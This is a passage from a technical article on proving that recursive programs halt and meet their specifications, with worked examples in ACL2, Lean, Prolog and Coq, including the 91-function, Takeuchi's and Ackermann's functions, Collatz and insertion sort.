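Some function always satisfies an equation of this form, provided that test, base and step are already defined. Let f(x) be base(y), where y is the first object in the sequence x, step(x), step(step(x)), ... that passes the test, or Nil if none passes. If none passes, the sequence starting from step(x) has no passing object either, so f(x) and f(step(x)) are both Nil and the equation holds. Interpreters have this form, and so does the "3n + 1" program, which halves even numbers and replaces an odd number n with 3n + 1 until it reaches 1. ACL2 could now accept this program's equation, although when Manolios and Moore wrote, nobody had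 proved that the program halts for every natural number.

The result does not extend to nested calls. Consider this definition:

```
k(x, flag) = if flag = 1 then x else k(1 + k(x, 0), 1)
```

The outer call is in tail position, but its argument contains another call. Setting flag to 0 gives k(x, 0) = k(1 + k(x, 0), 1). The right side simplifies to 1 + k(x, 0), so k(x, 0) = 1 + k(x, 0), the same equation as in Runaway.

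When an equation enters a theory without a termination proof, a theorem about a function's value no longer shows that the program returns it. Manolios and Moore's example is a program on the integers:

```
z(x) = if x = 0 then 0 else z(x − 1) × z(x + 1)
```

The program runs forever on any input except 0. For example, computing z(1) requires z(2), which requires z(1). Yet the equation determines every value. Since z(0) is 0, so are z(1) and z(−1), then z(2) and z(−2), and so on. ACL2 accepts the equation if the user points out that the constant function 0 satisfies it, and can then prove that z(x) = 0 for every x.

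Lean, a more recent programming language and proof assistant, offers a similar choice. Its manual page *Partial Fixpoint Recursion* explains that an equation is not contradictory if some function satisfies it. A programmer can also mark a function as "partial", which lets Lean run it without a termination proof. In proofs, Lean then treats the function as a constant whose definition is hidden, so almost nothing about its values can be proved.

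### Separate relations for success, failure and termination

In Prolog, a program defines relations rather than functions. The following program defines the natural numbers and addition, with s for successor and ":-" for "if":

```
nat(0).
nat(s(x)) :- nat(x).

add(0, y, y).
add(s(x), y, s(z)) :- add(x, y, z).
```

Here add(x, y, z) means that x + y = z. A query may leave any of the arguments unknown, and Prolog searches for values that make the query true.

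Turning such rules into "if and only if" statements can produce a contradiction. For example, the earlier Liar rule, which in Prolog is "p :- not p", would become "p if and only if not p". Stärk (1997), in *Formal verification of logic programs*, avoids this by replacing p with three new statements in the theory that his prover LPTP uses: p succeeds, p fails, and p terminates. Termination means that Prolog's search ends after finitely many answers and without an error.

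Since "not p" succeeds when p fails, the rule becomes "p succeeds if and only if p fails". One of Stärk's axioms is that nothing both succeeds and fails, so p does neither. Another is that whatever terminates either succeeds or fails, so p does not terminate. This is correct, because evaluating p in Prolog requires first evaluating p again. Stärk shows that the axioms are consistent for every program.

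Mesnard, Marianne and Payet (2026), in *Automated Theorem Proving for Prolog Verification*, work through the axioms for the addition program. Three of its definitions amount to the following:

```
nat_succeeds(x)          if and only if
    x = 0, or x = s(u) for some u with nat_succeeds(u)

add_succeeds(x, y, z)    if and only if
    x = 0 and y = z, or
    x = s(u) and z = s(w) for some u and w with add_succeeds(u, y, w)

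add_terminates(x, y, z)  if and only if
    add_terminates(u, y, w) for all u and w with x = s(u) and z = s(w)
```

The theorem is that add(x, y, z) terminates if x or z is a natural number. In the first case, x is a natural number, and the proof is by induction on x, with the claim covering all y and z.

- If x is 0, there is no u with 0 = s(u). The condition for termination therefore holds trivially.
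- If x is s(u), the induction hypothesis is that add(u, y, w) terminates for all y and w. By injectivity, u is the only object whose successor is x, so the condition for add(s(u), y, z) holds.

The same argument works by induction on z, because the third argument also loses one s at each step. Together, the two cases prove the theorem. Mesnard and colleagues also gave these statements and suitable induction axioms to the automated prover Vampire, which proved each statement in a fraction of a second.

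The theorem needs its condition. If x and z are both unknown and y is 0, Prolog finds the answers 0 + 0 = 0, 1 + 0 = 1, 2 + 0 = 2 and so on without end. Stärk proves that the theory matches Prolog's behaviour here. A query terminates exactly when the theory proves that it does. (General statements about infinitely many queries are harder, as a later section explains.)

The induction must also be restricted to objects for which nat succeeds. Stärk demonstrates this with another program:

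```
q       :- r(x).
r(f(x)) :- r(x).
```

Suppose the language has one constant, c, and one function symbol, f, and induction covers every object. The query r(c) terminates because no rule applies to it, and if r(x) terminates, so does r(f(x)). Induction would then prove that r(x) terminates for every x, and therefore that q terminates. In fact q does not terminate, because it calls r with x unbound. Prolog binds x to f(x₁), then x₁ to f(x₂), and never stops. LPTP avoids this false conclusion by allowing induction only over objects for which a given relation succeeds.

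An answer is guaranteed only if both success and termination have been proved. For example, a program may consist of the two rules "p :- p" and "p", in that order. The theory proves that p succeeds because the second rule states it, but Prolog tries the first rule first and repeats it for ever.

LPTP's approach has its own drawbacks. It needs three versions of every relation, and it counts a negated query as terminating only if the query's arguments contain no unknowns. It also excludes some common features of Prolog, including the cut, a command that abandons the remaining alternatives in a search.

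The three remedies differ mainly in when they deal with termination. Cartwright and McCarthy's theory and LPTP both accept a program like Runaway, and in both one can prove that it never produces a result, but later proofs may have to exclude ⊥ or establish that a query terminates. ACL2's standard rule rejects Runaway at the start. Any function whose definition it accepts has an ordinary value for every input, so proofs can use it like any other function in algebra.

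### Equations that leave too much open

A theory that accepts programs before anyone knows whether they halt must handle equations that are too weak. The program f(x) = f(x) never returns a value, but every function satisfies its equation, so the equation adds nothing as an axiom and doesn't imply that f(x) is ⊥.

The function that the program computes is the least defined solution, which has a value only where the program returns one. To state this, Cartwright and McCarthy use an order on values in which a ⊑ b means that a is ⊥ or a equals b. Their minimization schema applies to any function φ that the language can express:

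```
if   (the right side of the program, with φ in place of f) ⊑ φ(x)  for every x,
then f(x) ⊑ φ(x)  for every x
```

The conclusion means that wherever f has a value other than ⊥, φ has the same value. The schema is true because every result of the program appears after finitely many rounds of calculation. The first round starts with the function that is ⊥ everywhere, which is below every φ in this order. Each round substitutes the current function into the right side of the program to get the next one. If the current function is below φ, the premise ensures that the next one is too.

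For f(x) = f(x), let φ be ⊥ everywhere. The premise ⊥ ⊑ ⊥ is true, so the conclusion f(x) ⊑ ⊥ holds, and f(x) is ⊥. McCarthy's recursion induction also follows from the schema, because any function that satisfies the equation defining f agrees with f wherever f has a value.

Cartwright and McCarthy's alternative needs no new schema. It limits the depth of recursion with an extra argument n, much like ACL2's clock. Let r(0, x) be ⊥, and let r(n, x) be the right side of the program with r(n − 1, …) in place of each call to f. Then f(x) has a value other than ⊥ exactly when r(n, x) does for some n. For the program f(x) = f(x), this gives r(n, x) = r(n − 1, x), and ordinary induction on n shows that r(n, x) is always ⊥.

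The minimization schema can also establish partial correctness. A standard test case is the 91-function, which McCarthy devised:

```
f91(x) = if x > 100 then x − 10 else f91(f91(x + 11))
```

For example, f91(99) calls f91(110), which is 100. It then needs f91(100), which calls f91(111), which is 101, and finally f91(101) is 91. The claim is that whenever the program halts on an integer x, it returns x − 10 if x is above 100 and 91 otherwise. Let φ be the function that this claim describes, without any recursion:

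```
φ(x) = if x > 100 then x − 10 else 91
```

The premise of the schema requires putting φ into the right side of the program and comparing the result with φ(x). There are four cases:

```
x > 100         x − 10                          which is φ(x)
90 ≤ x ≤ 100    φ(φ(x + 11)) = φ(x + 1) = 91    which is φ(x)
x < 90          φ(φ(x + 11)) = φ(91) = 91       which is φ(x)
x = ⊥           ⊥                               which is φ(x)
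```

In the second case, x + 11 is at least 101, so φ subtracts 10 and leaves x + 1. This is between 91 and 101, and φ gives 91 for every number in that range. In the third case, x + 11 is at most 100, so the first application of φ already gives 91. The premise therefore holds, and the schema gives f91(x) ⊑ φ(x) for every x. The proof uses no induction beyond the schema itself, but someone has to find φ, and Cartwright and McCarthy note that the schema's usefulness depends on being able to name a suitable function.

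The proof does not show that f91 ever halts, since f91(x) ⊑ φ(x) would also be true if f91(x) were always ⊥. Termination is difficult to prove because of the nested call. In flatten, the measure could ignore the result of the inner call, but in f91 that result is the only argument of the outer call. The natural measure for x up to 100 is 101 − x. It decreases at the outer call only if f91(x + 11) is greater than x, which is a fact about the function being defined. Breitner (2025), in *McCarthy 91 function using partial_fixpoint*, explains that Lean rejects the plain definition for this reason, and that supplying the measure does not help.

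Lean's partial fixpoints avoid the problem. As Breitner describes in *F91 in Lean* (2025), they let a programmer define a function that may return no result, and prove facts about it, without first proving that it halts. For such functions, Lean also generates a partial correctness theorem for showing that any result the function returns has a given property. For the 91-function, one can first prove that any result for an input x is greater than x − 11, then use this to show that the measure falls.

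## Proving that a program halts

In a theory that includes ⊥, termination is an ordinary statement that can be proved by induction. For example, append halts because append(u, v) is always a list. List induction was enough to prove that append halts, and course-of-values induction was enough for alt, because both programs call themselves only on tails of the original list. But many programs call themselves on data that are not part of the original argument.

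### Induction on a measure

Quicksort is a standard example. It takes the first item p of a list and divides the other items into those that are at most p and those that are greater. It sorts these two lists by calling itself, then joins the results with p in between:

```
sort(Nil)        = Nil
sort(Cons(p, t)) = append(sort(low(p, t)), Cons(p, sort(high(p, t))))
```

*Intrinsically Correct Algorithms and Recursive Coalgebras* (Alexandru, Urbat and Wissmann, 2025) uses the example of the list [7, 5, 9, 8, 4], which Quicksort divides into [5, 4], 7 and [9, 8]. Neither [5, 4] nor [9, 8] is a tail of the original list, so course-of-values induction on tails gives no hypothesis about them.

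Both lists are shorter than the original, though, so we can use induction on length. Let Q(n) be the statement "sort(u) is a list for every list u of length n". We prove Q(n) by course-of-values induction. For a list Cons(p, t) of length n, the lists low(p, t) and high(p, t) are never longer than t, which has n − 1 items. This lemma follows by list induction on t. By the induction hypothesis, sort returns a list for both low(p, t) and high(p, t), and append and Cons turn these results into another list.

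The length is a measure in the same sense as in ACL2's rule for admitting definitions, because it falls at every recursive call. Cartwright and McCarthy's general method for proving a property of all data is to prove, for every n, that all data of measure n have the property. They add that "structural induction" was perhaps a misnomer, because such induction no longer follows the structure of the data, and mathematicians had always seen induction in this more general way.

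The termination checkers built into many proof assistants accept only recursive calls on direct parts of the argument. Alexandru and colleagues explain that these checkers reject Quicksort unless the programmer uses a well-founded order. Their approach separates such a program into a part that splits the input and a part that combines the results. If the splitting part always produces smaller inputs under that order and the combining part halts, the program halts, whatever results the combining part produces. The termination proof for Quicksort would still be valid if append were replaced with a function that throws half the items away.

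Sometimes the data do not shrink at all. A program called gopher, from a larger example in Cartwright and McCarthy's memo, rearranges a tree until its leftmost leaf hangs directly from the top. In the notation for trees used earlier, it is:

```
gopher(Node(Leaf(a), r))    = Node(Leaf(a), r)
gopher(Node(Node(p, q), r)) = gopher(Node(p, Node(q, r)))
```

The tree in the recursive call has as many leaves as the original tree and is not a subtree of it. But its left branch has shrunk from Node(p, q) to p, so the number of leaves in the left branch is a suitable measure. A measure must decrease with each recursive call, but it may depend on only one aspect of the input.

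### When the measure depends on the result

For Quicksort and gopher, one can compare the measures before knowing anything about the values that the program returns. Takeuchi's function, which Cartwright and McCarthy call a "more exotic" example, does not allow this. It works on all integers, including negative ones:

```
tak(x, y, z) = if x ≤ y then y
               else tak(tak(x − 1, y, z),
                        tak(y − 1, z, x),
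                        tak(z − 1, x, y))
```

In Takeuchi's function, the arguments of the outer call are the results of three inner calls, so we can't tell whether a measure falls at the outer call without knowing what the inner calls return. The 91-function raised the same difficulty, and its termination proof relied on first proving a fact about any result it might return. For Takeuchi's function, a single induction proves both the value and termination.

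The claim is that tak(x, y, z) equals the following function, which has no recursion:

```
tak0(x, y, z) = IF x ≤ y THEN y ELSE IF y ≤ z THEN z ELSE x
```

Since tak0 always returns an integer, the claim implies that tak halts. The measure is 0 if x ≤ y. Otherwise, write p for x − y and q for z − y. The measure is then:

```
q ≥ 2          p + q(q − 1)/2 − 1
q = 0 or 1     p
q = −1         (p + 1)(p + 2)/2 − 1
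q ≤ −2         (p − q)(p − q + 1)/2 − p − 1
```

The memo's definition of this measure names its two arguments n1 and n2 and then refers to them as m and n. With that slip repaired, the measure falls at all four recursive calls. For the three inner calls, this takes only algebra. The induction hypothesis then says that they return the values of tak0, which leaves three cases for the outer call when x > y:

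- If y ≤ z, the first inner call returns y or z and the second returns z. The first argument of the outer call is at most its second, so the outer call returns z at once.
- If z ≤ y − 2, the inner calls return x − 1 and x as the first two arguments, and the outer call returns x at once.
- If z = y − 1, the outer call is tak(x − 1, y − 1, x), which has further work to do. The original call has measure p(p + 1)/2 + p, and the outer call has measure p(p + 1)/2 + p − 1, which is exactly one less. The hypothesis therefore applies to the outer call too, and its value is x.

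In each case, the result agrees with tak0(x, y, z). For example, tak(2, 1, 0) has measure 2. Its outer call is tak(1, 0, 2), with measure 1, and the outer call of that is tak(0, 2, 1), with measure 0 and value 2. The third argument rises from 0 to 2 in the first step, so no simple count of the arguments would have worked as the measure.

The measure also falls at the third inner call, whose result the program often does not use. If a measure falls at every call, needed or not, the program halts even under call-by-value, which most Lisp systems use. The earlier program morris has no such measure, because one of its calls repeats the original arguments.

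### Pairs and ordinals

So far every measure has been a natural number. Ackermann's function shows why one might want something larger. Its usual definition, for natural numbers m and n, is:

```
A(0, n) = n + 1
A(m, 0) = A(m − 1, 1)               if m > 0
A(m, n) = A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1))     if m > 0 and n > 0
```

At each call, either m decreases, or m stays the same and n decreases. But when m decreases, the new second argument can be enormous, so m + n cannot serve as a measure.

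Any natural-number measure for this program must grow about as fast as Ackermann's function. For m ≥ 2 and n ≥ 1, let k be A(m, n − 1). To compute A(m, n), the program calls A(m − 1, k), which calls A(m − 1, k − 1), and so on down to A(m − 1, 0). The measure must fall at each call, so the measure of the original arguments is greater than k.

The pair (m, n) is a better measure. The lexicographic order ranks pairs as a dictionary ranks words, so (m, n) comes below (m′, n′) if m < m′, or if m = m′ and n < n′. This order is well-founded, because in a descending chain the first number can drop only finitely many times, and while it stays the same, the second can drop only finitely many times. But a chain starting at (1, 0) can be arbitrarily long, because every pair (0, n) lies below (1, 0).

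Ordinals express the same order with single numbers. They start with the natural numbers and continue with ω, the first ordinal greater than every natural number, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. The first ordinal after all of those is ω·2, followed by ω·2 + 1 and eventually ω·3. The pair (m, n) corresponds to the ordinal ω·m + n, and the first ordinal beyond all of these is ω². Like the natural numbers, the ordinals have no infinite descending chain, so course-of-values induction works for them.

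Cartwright and McCarthy use the measure ω·m + n to prove that A(m, n) is always a number. The case m = 0 is immediate. If n is 0, the only recursive call has measure ω·(m − 1) + 1, which is less than ω·m. Otherwise, the inner call A(m, n − 1) has measure ω·m + (n − 1), so by the induction hypothesis it returns some number k. The outer call then has measure ω·(m − 1) + k, which is less than ω·m + n however large k is, so the hypothesis applies again.

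The computation of A(2, 1) takes 14 calls, counting the original one. Here each call stands under the call that made it, indented one step further, with its measure on the right:

```
A(2, 1)                      ω·2 + 1
  A(2, 0)                    ω·2
    A(1, 1)                  ω + 1
      A(1, 0)                ω
        A(0, 1) = 2          1
      A(0, 2) = 3            2
  A(1, 3)                    ω + 3
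    A(1, 2)                  ω + 2
      A(1, 1)                ω + 1
        A(1, 0)              ω
          A(0, 1) = 2        1
        A(0, 2) = 3          2
      A(0, 3) = 4            3
    A(0, 4) = 5              4
```

The result is 5. Every call has a lower measure than the call that made it, though measures need not fall from one line to the next. The call A(1, 3) shows the benefit of using an ordinal. Its second argument, 3, is the result of A(2, 0), and the measure would still have fallen below ω·2 + 1 if that result had been a million.

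To use such a measure, a first-order theory needs a finite notation for ordinals and a definition of their order, and each notation covers only the ordinals below some bound. Cartwright and McCarthy expected that most proofs in practice would need only ordinals below ω^ω. One can write these ordinals as polynomials in ω, such as ω²·3 + ω·5 + 7, and compare them by their coefficients, starting with the highest power.

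They also describe Ackermann's function as an example "requiring" induction up to ω². The measure does require it, but the theorem can be proved by two ordinary inductions on natural numbers, one inside the other, which induction up to ω² combines into one. The outer induction is on m and shows that A(m, n) is a number for every n. Its step assumes this for m − 1 and proves it for m by induction on n. A(m, 0) equals A(m − 1, 1), which is a number by the outer hypothesis. For n > 0, A(m, n) equals A(m − 1, k), where k is A(m, n − 1). By the inner hypothesis k is a number, so A(m − 1, k) is a number by the outer hypothesis, which covers every second argument.

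Pairs are also useful for less artificial functions, such as unification, which makes two expressions match by replacing their variables. To unify two compound expressions, the procedure first matches their left halves, then makes the resulting replacements in the right halves and matches those. Size alone is not a measure, because a replacement can make the right halves much larger. But each replacement also permanently removes a variable, and if the left halves already match, no replacement happens and the right halves are smaller than the whole expressions. The pair consisting of the number of distinct variables, followed by the size, therefore decreases at every recursive call.

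In *Automating the Derivation of Unification Algorithms*, Waldinger (2025) gave the theorem prover Snark a specification, and Snark proved that a suitable output exists for every input. The program is derived from that proof, whereas the usual practice is to write the program first and then prove that it halts. Where the proof uses an induction hypothesis, the program has a recursive call. The hypothesis covers only inputs that are lower in a well-founded relation, so the proof also provides the argument that the program terminates.

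### A valid termination proof for the wrong function

In Cartwright and McCarthy's memo, the second case of Ackermann's function is A(m − 1, 0), not A(m − 1, 1) as in the definition above. The 0 appears in both the equation and the proof, in the memo published in March 1979 and in the computer file of its text, dated 15 March.

With this change, the function is merely n + 1, whatever m is. The proof is by induction on m. For m = 0, the first case of the definition gives n + 1. Now assume that A(m, n) = n + 1 for every n, and use induction on n to prove the same for m + 1:

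```
A(m + 1, 0)     = A(m, 0)            = 1
A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n))  = A(m, n + 1)  = n + 2
```

The first line uses the assumption about m. The second uses the inner hypothesis that A(m + 1, n) = n + 1, then the assumption about m. So A(2, 1) is 2 instead of 5, and A is now the successor function instead of a function that grows faster than any tower of exponents.

The termination proof is nevertheless correct. It needs only that ω·(m − 1) is less than ω·m, just as the usual definition needs ω·(m − 1) + 1 to be less than ω·m. For the program in the memo, the plain number m + n would also work as the measure, in place of a pair. Once one knows that A(m, n − 1) is n, the outer call is A(m − 1, n), so m + n falls at every call.

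A termination proof shows that a program returns some value, but not that the value is the intended one. In this case, a single test would have been more informative than the proof, because A(1, 0) is 2 under the usual definition and 1 under the memo's. Only a proof about the value, like the one for Takeuchi's function, would have failed at the faulty line.

### Finding termination proofs automatically

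In all these examples, a person had to think of the measure. Arkoudas (1996) complains in *On the termination of recursive algorithms in pure first-order functional languages* that the Boyer–Moore prover left this to its users, who had to supply the measure or state lemmas that led the prover to it. Beginners often could not.

Arkoudas's alternative always measures data by size and uses a small set of rules to compare sizes. Some rules show that one expression is no larger than another, such as the reverse of a list and the list itself. Others show that an expression is strictly smaller. For Quicksort, low(p, t) is no larger than t, and t is strictly smaller than Cons(p, t), so low(p, t) is strictly smaller than Cons(p, t). Christoph Walther's earlier method produced a list of conditions and relied on a separate induction prover to check them. Arkoudas's procedure needs no separate prover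 and always returns yes or no. It recognises fewer programs than Walther's, but it quickly verified Quicksort, several other sorting programs and programs for greatest common divisors. A "no" means only that the procedure found no proof. It cannot prove that Ackermann's function halts, because its measures are natural numbers based on size.

In 2001, Chin Soon Lee, Neil Jones and Amir Ben-Amram published a method that handles Ackermann's function without any ordinals. They called its basis the size-change principle. For each recursive call in the program, the method records what is known about the size of each new argument compared with the old ones:

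```
A(m, n) calls A(m − 1, …)     new m < old m
A(m, n) calls A(m, n − 1)     new m ≤ old m,   new n < old n
```

A program that never halts must make an infinite sequence of nested calls. A program therefore halts if every infinite sequence its text allows would make some value fall infinitely often without ever rising, which natural numbers and finite data cannot do. In Ackermann's function, m never rises from one call to the next. If an infinite sequence contained infinitely many calls of the form A(m − 1, …), m would fall infinitely often, which is impossible. Otherwise, every call from some point on would have the form A(m, n − 1), and n would fall forever, which is also impossible.

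A value may also move from one parameter to another, as in this program on natural numbers:

```
swap(x, y) = if x = 0 then y else swap(y, x − 1)
```

After one call, x may be larger than before, because it takes the old value of y. After two calls, x has become x − 1 and y has become y − 1. The method finds this by combining the records of successive calls. If the first call makes y less than the old x, and the second makes x at most that y, then x has fallen over the two calls. For any two parameters, a record can contain only "less than", "at most" or nothing, so a program has finitely many possible records. The method combines them until no new ones appear. It then examines each record that leads from a function back to itself and stays the same when combined with itself. If some parameter falls below its own old value in every such record, the program halts on all inputs.

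The test is fully automatic, but Lee and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, and all known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. The test also fails to prove that some simple programs halt. For example, a program that counts i up to a limit n by calling itself on i + 1 and n halts because n − i falls with each call, but the basic method compares only the parameters, and neither i nor n ever falls. Takeuchi's function is harder still, because the sizes of its new arguments depend on what the function returns.

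### Why no method decides every case

One can improve these methods indefinitely, but none will ever settle every program. Suppose someone had written a program h that always halts and decides halting. That is, h(p, x) returns T if the program p halts on the input x, and F if it does not. In Lisp, a program is itself a list, so it can also be an input. Now consider this program:

```
d(p) = if h(p, p) then d(p) else Nil
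```

Let D be the text of d, and run d on D. If h(D, D) is T, meaning that d halts on D, then d calls itself on D forever. If h(D, D) is F, meaning that d does not halt on D, then d returns Nil. Either way h is wrong, so h cannot exist. This is the halting problem, and the argument goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936.

Termination proofs usually concern all inputs rather than one, but this does not help. Given a program p and an input x, write a new program that ignores its own input and runs p on x. The new program halts on every input exactly when p halts on x, so a method for deciding termination on all inputs would also decide the halting problem. Arkoudas accordingly calls his own method "bound to be incomplete". Any method that always answers and never approves a faulty program must turn down some programs that do halt. (Any one theory, likewise, leaves some halting programs without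 a proof, as a later section explains.)

The 3n + 1 program, which ACL2 could accept without a termination proof, shows how short an unsettled case can be:

```
c(n) = if n = 1 then 1
       else if n is even then c(n/2)
       else c(3n + 1)
```

Starting from 7, the program goes up to 22, down to 11, up to 34, and reaches 1 after 16 steps. The Collatz conjecture is that the program halts for every positive integer. It is still open. Vasilyev's *Up or down at every integer* and Petojević and Tamura's *Coalescence of orbits, natural density of invariant sets and primes*, both published in November 2026, treat it as a conjecture.

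Course-of-values induction would prove the Collatz conjecture if we could show that every number above 1 eventually leads to a smaller one. As Petojević and Tamura recount, Terras and Everett proved this for almost all positive integers, meaning that the proportion of exceptions up to N tends to zero as N grows. Terence Tao later proved that, for any bound that tends to infinity with the starting number, however slowly, almost all starting numbers eventually lead to a number below the bound, in a slightly different sense of "almost all". In 2026 Lech Mazur released a result, with a Lean proof, that a positive fraction of all starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps, according to ProofAtlas, a website for mathematics by AI agents.

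None of these results proves that the program halts, because the induction step must hold for every number above 1. If even one of these numbers never led to a smaller one, the program would run for ever on it.

Small changes to the program can make it possible to prove that it halts. Vasilyev combines the step 3n + 1 with the halving that always follows it, so that odd numbers go to (3n + 1)/2, and then sends some odd numbers to (n + 1)/2 instead. If he does this for the numbers that leave a remainder of 9 or 15 when divided by 16, an eighth of all integers, then every starting number provably reaches 1. A cleverer choice gives the same result while changing the rule for only 4.3 per cent of all integers. Changing the rule for finitely many numbers does not affect whether some starting number leads to ever larger values. Vasilyev also cites work by Yolcu, Aaronson and Heule, who proved termination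 for several variants by computer. But no algorithm can decide termination for all programs of this general kind, which choose a linear step according to a remainder.

### Halting without a time limit

A natural-number measure gives some information about running time because it limits how deeply calls can nest. Each nested call lowers the measure by at least one, so a program that starts with measure 10 can have at most 10 further calls nested inside one another. Append, whose measure is the length of the first list, reaches this limit exactly. An ordinal measure gives no such limit. A chain that starts at ω can drop to any natural number at its first step and then descend one at a time, so it always ends, but its starting point does not limit the number of steps.

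Ackermann's function illustrates the difference. With the usual definition, simple inductions show that A(1, n) = n + 2, A(2, n) = 2n + 3 and A(3, n) = 2ⁿ⁺³ − 3. The next row starts with A(4, 0) = 13 and A(4, 1) = 65,533. A(4, 2) equals A(3, 65533), which is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ − 3, a number with 19,729 digits.

The termination proof covers A(4, 2) as well as A(2, 1), so the program will return either value after finitely many steps, provided that the machine never runs out of time or storage. But the program produces larger numbers only by adding 1, in the case A(0, n). To reach A(4, 2), it has to produce every number from 5 upwards, with at least one call for each, which takes more than 10¹⁹⁷²⁷ calls. A machine that had made a billion billion calls per second since the beginning of the universe would have completed fewer than 10³⁶.

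## Proving that the output meets the specification

To prove that a program returns the right value, one must first write its specification as a formula. The formula has two parts, neither of which gives a method for computing the output. The precondition, Pre(x), defines the allowed inputs. The input-output relation, Post(x, z), holds when z is an acceptable output for the input x. For a program that computes whole-number square roots, Pre(x) could be "x is a natural number" and Post(x, z) could be "z is a natural number and z² ≤ x < (z + 1)²".

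In a theory with ⊥, total correctness is then a single formula:

```
for every x, if Pre(x), then f(x) ≠ ⊥ and Post(x, f(x))
```

Moving f(x) ≠ ⊥ into the hypothesis turns the formula into a statement of partial correctness. In ACL2 the formula doesn't need this condition, because ACL2 normally requires a termination proof before it accepts a definition.

### Insertion sort

Insertion sort takes items one at a time and puts each in its place among those it has already sorted. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook for the proof assistant Coq, writes it as two recursive programs on lists of numbers:

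```
insert(i, Nil)        = Cons(i, Nil)
insert(i, Cons(h, t)) = if i ≤ h then Cons(i, Cons(h, t))
                        else Cons(h, insert(i, t))

isort(Nil)            = Nil
isort(Cons(h, t))     = insert(h, isort(t))
```

For example, isort([3, 1, 2]) becomes insert(3, isort([1, 2])), then insert(3, [1, 2]), and finally [1, 2, 3]. Both isort and insert call themselves only on the tail of a list, so list induction proves that they halt.

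A list is sorted if no item is greater than the one after it:

```
sorted(Nil) and sorted(Cons(x, Nil)) are true
sorted(Cons(x, Cons(y, t)))  if and only if  x ≤ y and sorted(Cons(y, t))
```

The program insert has the precondition that its input list is sorted. Otherwise the output may not be sorted either. For example, insert(2, [3, 1]) is [2, 3, 1]. The lemma to prove is therefore "if sorted(u), then sorted(insert(i, u))", and the proof is by induction on u.

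- If u is Nil, the output is the one-item list [i], which is sorted.
- Assume the lemma for t, and suppose that Cons(h, t) is sorted. Then t is sorted too, and by the induction hypothesis so is insert(i, t). If i ≤ h, the output is Cons(i, Cons(h, t)), which is sorted. If i > h, the output is Cons(h, insert(i, t)), and it remains only to compare h with the first item of insert(i, t). By the definition of insert, that item is either i or the first item of t. Both are at least h, the latter because Cons(h, t) is sorted.

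*Complete first-order reasoning for functional programs* uses this lemma to show what induction contributes. Substituting into the definitions of insert and sorted, however many times, cannot prove it. With the claim for the tail added as an assumption, applying the definition of insert to two inputs and the definition of sorted to four is enough for an automatic solver to finish the proof.

A short induction on u now proves that isort(u) is sorted for every list u. In the base case, nil is sorted. In the inductive step, the hypothesis that isort(t) is sorted satisfies the lemma's precondition, so insert(h, isort(t)) is sorted as well.

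### A specification that the wrong program meets

Here is a much faster program whose output is also always sorted:

```
quick(u) = Nil
```

The proof is immediate, because Nil is sorted. The program is useless, but the specification "the output is sorted" does not exclude it. (Specifications as weak as this are a particular danger when an AI writes the program, as a later section explains.)

The missing condition is that the output is a rearrangement of the input. One way to define this is to let count(a, u) be the number of times a occurs in u, and call v a rearrangement of u if count(a, v) = count(a, u) for every a. The program quick now fails on every list except Nil. A program that returns its input unchanged meets the new condition but not the old one, so the specification needs both.

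The extra condition requires another lemma and another theorem. The lemma is that insert(i, u) is a rearrangement of Cons(i, u). If u is Nil, or if u is Cons(h, t) and i ≤ h, the two lists are the same. Otherwise the output is Cons(h, insert(i, t)). By the induction hypothesis, this contains h, i and the items of t, as does Cons(i, Cons(h, t)). The lemma has no precondition, because insert never loses or duplicates an item, even when the list is out of order. The theorem is that isort(u) is a rearrangement of u, which also follows by induction. If isort(t) is a rearrangement of t, then by the lemma insert(h, isort(t)) is a rearrangement of Cons(h, t).

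Some verifiers let programmers include the specification and the termination measure in the program text. In Filliâtre's *Insertion sort (lists)*, written for the verifier Why3, the heading of the function `insert` contains the precondition, the two conditions on the output and the measure used to prove termination.

The two conditions determine the output completely for numbers, but they may not for records. If a program sorts employees by age, the specification allows two employees of the same age to appear in either order, so users can't rely on it to keep them in their original order.

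Pomona College's *Insertion sort*, an earlier edition of the textbook chapter, warns that one can prove that a program meets its specification but not that the specification is right. As a partial check, it recommends defining "sorted" in a second way and proving the two definitions equivalent. The second definition requires that, for every pair of positions i < j, the item at position i is at most the item at position j. This check would catch a slip in either definition but not the omission of the rearrangement condition, since both definitions concern only order.

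The choice of definition also affects how hard the proofs are. The lemma about insert is easy to prove with the definition that compares neighbours. The chapter's author also proved it directly from the definition that uses positions, but the proof was "quite long and complicated". It is much easier to prove the theorem for the neighbour definition first and then use the equivalence of the two definitions to transfer it to the one with positions.

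### When a true statement cannot carry its own induction

In a proof by induction over lists, we assume only that the statement holds for t and prove that it holds for Cons(a, t). A weaker statement leaves less to prove about Cons(a, t), but also lets us assume less about t. A statement can therefore be true of every list and still be too weak to serve as the induction hypothesis in its own proof.

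The reversal of a list provides two examples. The simplest program for it is:

```
reverse(Nil)        = Nil
reverse(Cons(a, t)) = append(reverse(t), [a])
```

Suppose we want to prove that reverse(reverse(u)) = u for every list u. The induction hypothesis is reverse(reverse(t)) = t. By the definition, reverse(reverse(Cons(a, t))) is reverse(append(reverse(t), [a])). The hypothesis does not apply, because an append now separates the two reversals. The proof needs a lemma that moves the outer reversal past the append:

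```
reverse(append(v, [a])) = Cons(a, reverse(v))     for every list v
```

With reverse(t) for v, the lemma turns the expression into Cons(a, reverse(reverse(t))), which is Cons(a, t) by the hypothesis.

The lemma has its own proof by induction on v. If v is Nil, both sides are [a]. If v is Cons(b, s), the calculation is:

```
reverse(append(Cons(b, s), [a]))
  = reverse(Cons(b, append(s, [a])))          append
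  = append(reverse(append(s, [a])), [b])      reverse
  = append(Cons(a, reverse(s)), [b])          induction hypothesis
  = Cons(a, append(reverse(s), [b]))          append
  = Cons(a, reverse(Cons(b, s)))              reverse
```

The lemma covers every list v, although the theorem uses it only for lists of the form reverse(t), because an induction on t for the narrower statement would get stuck again on two nested appends. The prover that Boyer and Moore describe in *Proving Theorems About LISP Functions* (1975) found the wider lemma by itself and completed the proof in eight seconds. *Some simple examples of proofs* (1984), a draft chapter in McCarthy's files, proves the more general law that reverse(append(u, v)) = append(reverse(v), reverse(u)) and derives the theorem from it.

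The program reverse is slow because each append copies the list that it extends. Reversing a thousand items copies 499,500 of them. A faster program keeps the part it has already reversed in an extra argument, called an accumulator:

```
rev(Nil, v)        = v
rev(Cons(a, t), v) = rev(t, Cons(a, v))
```

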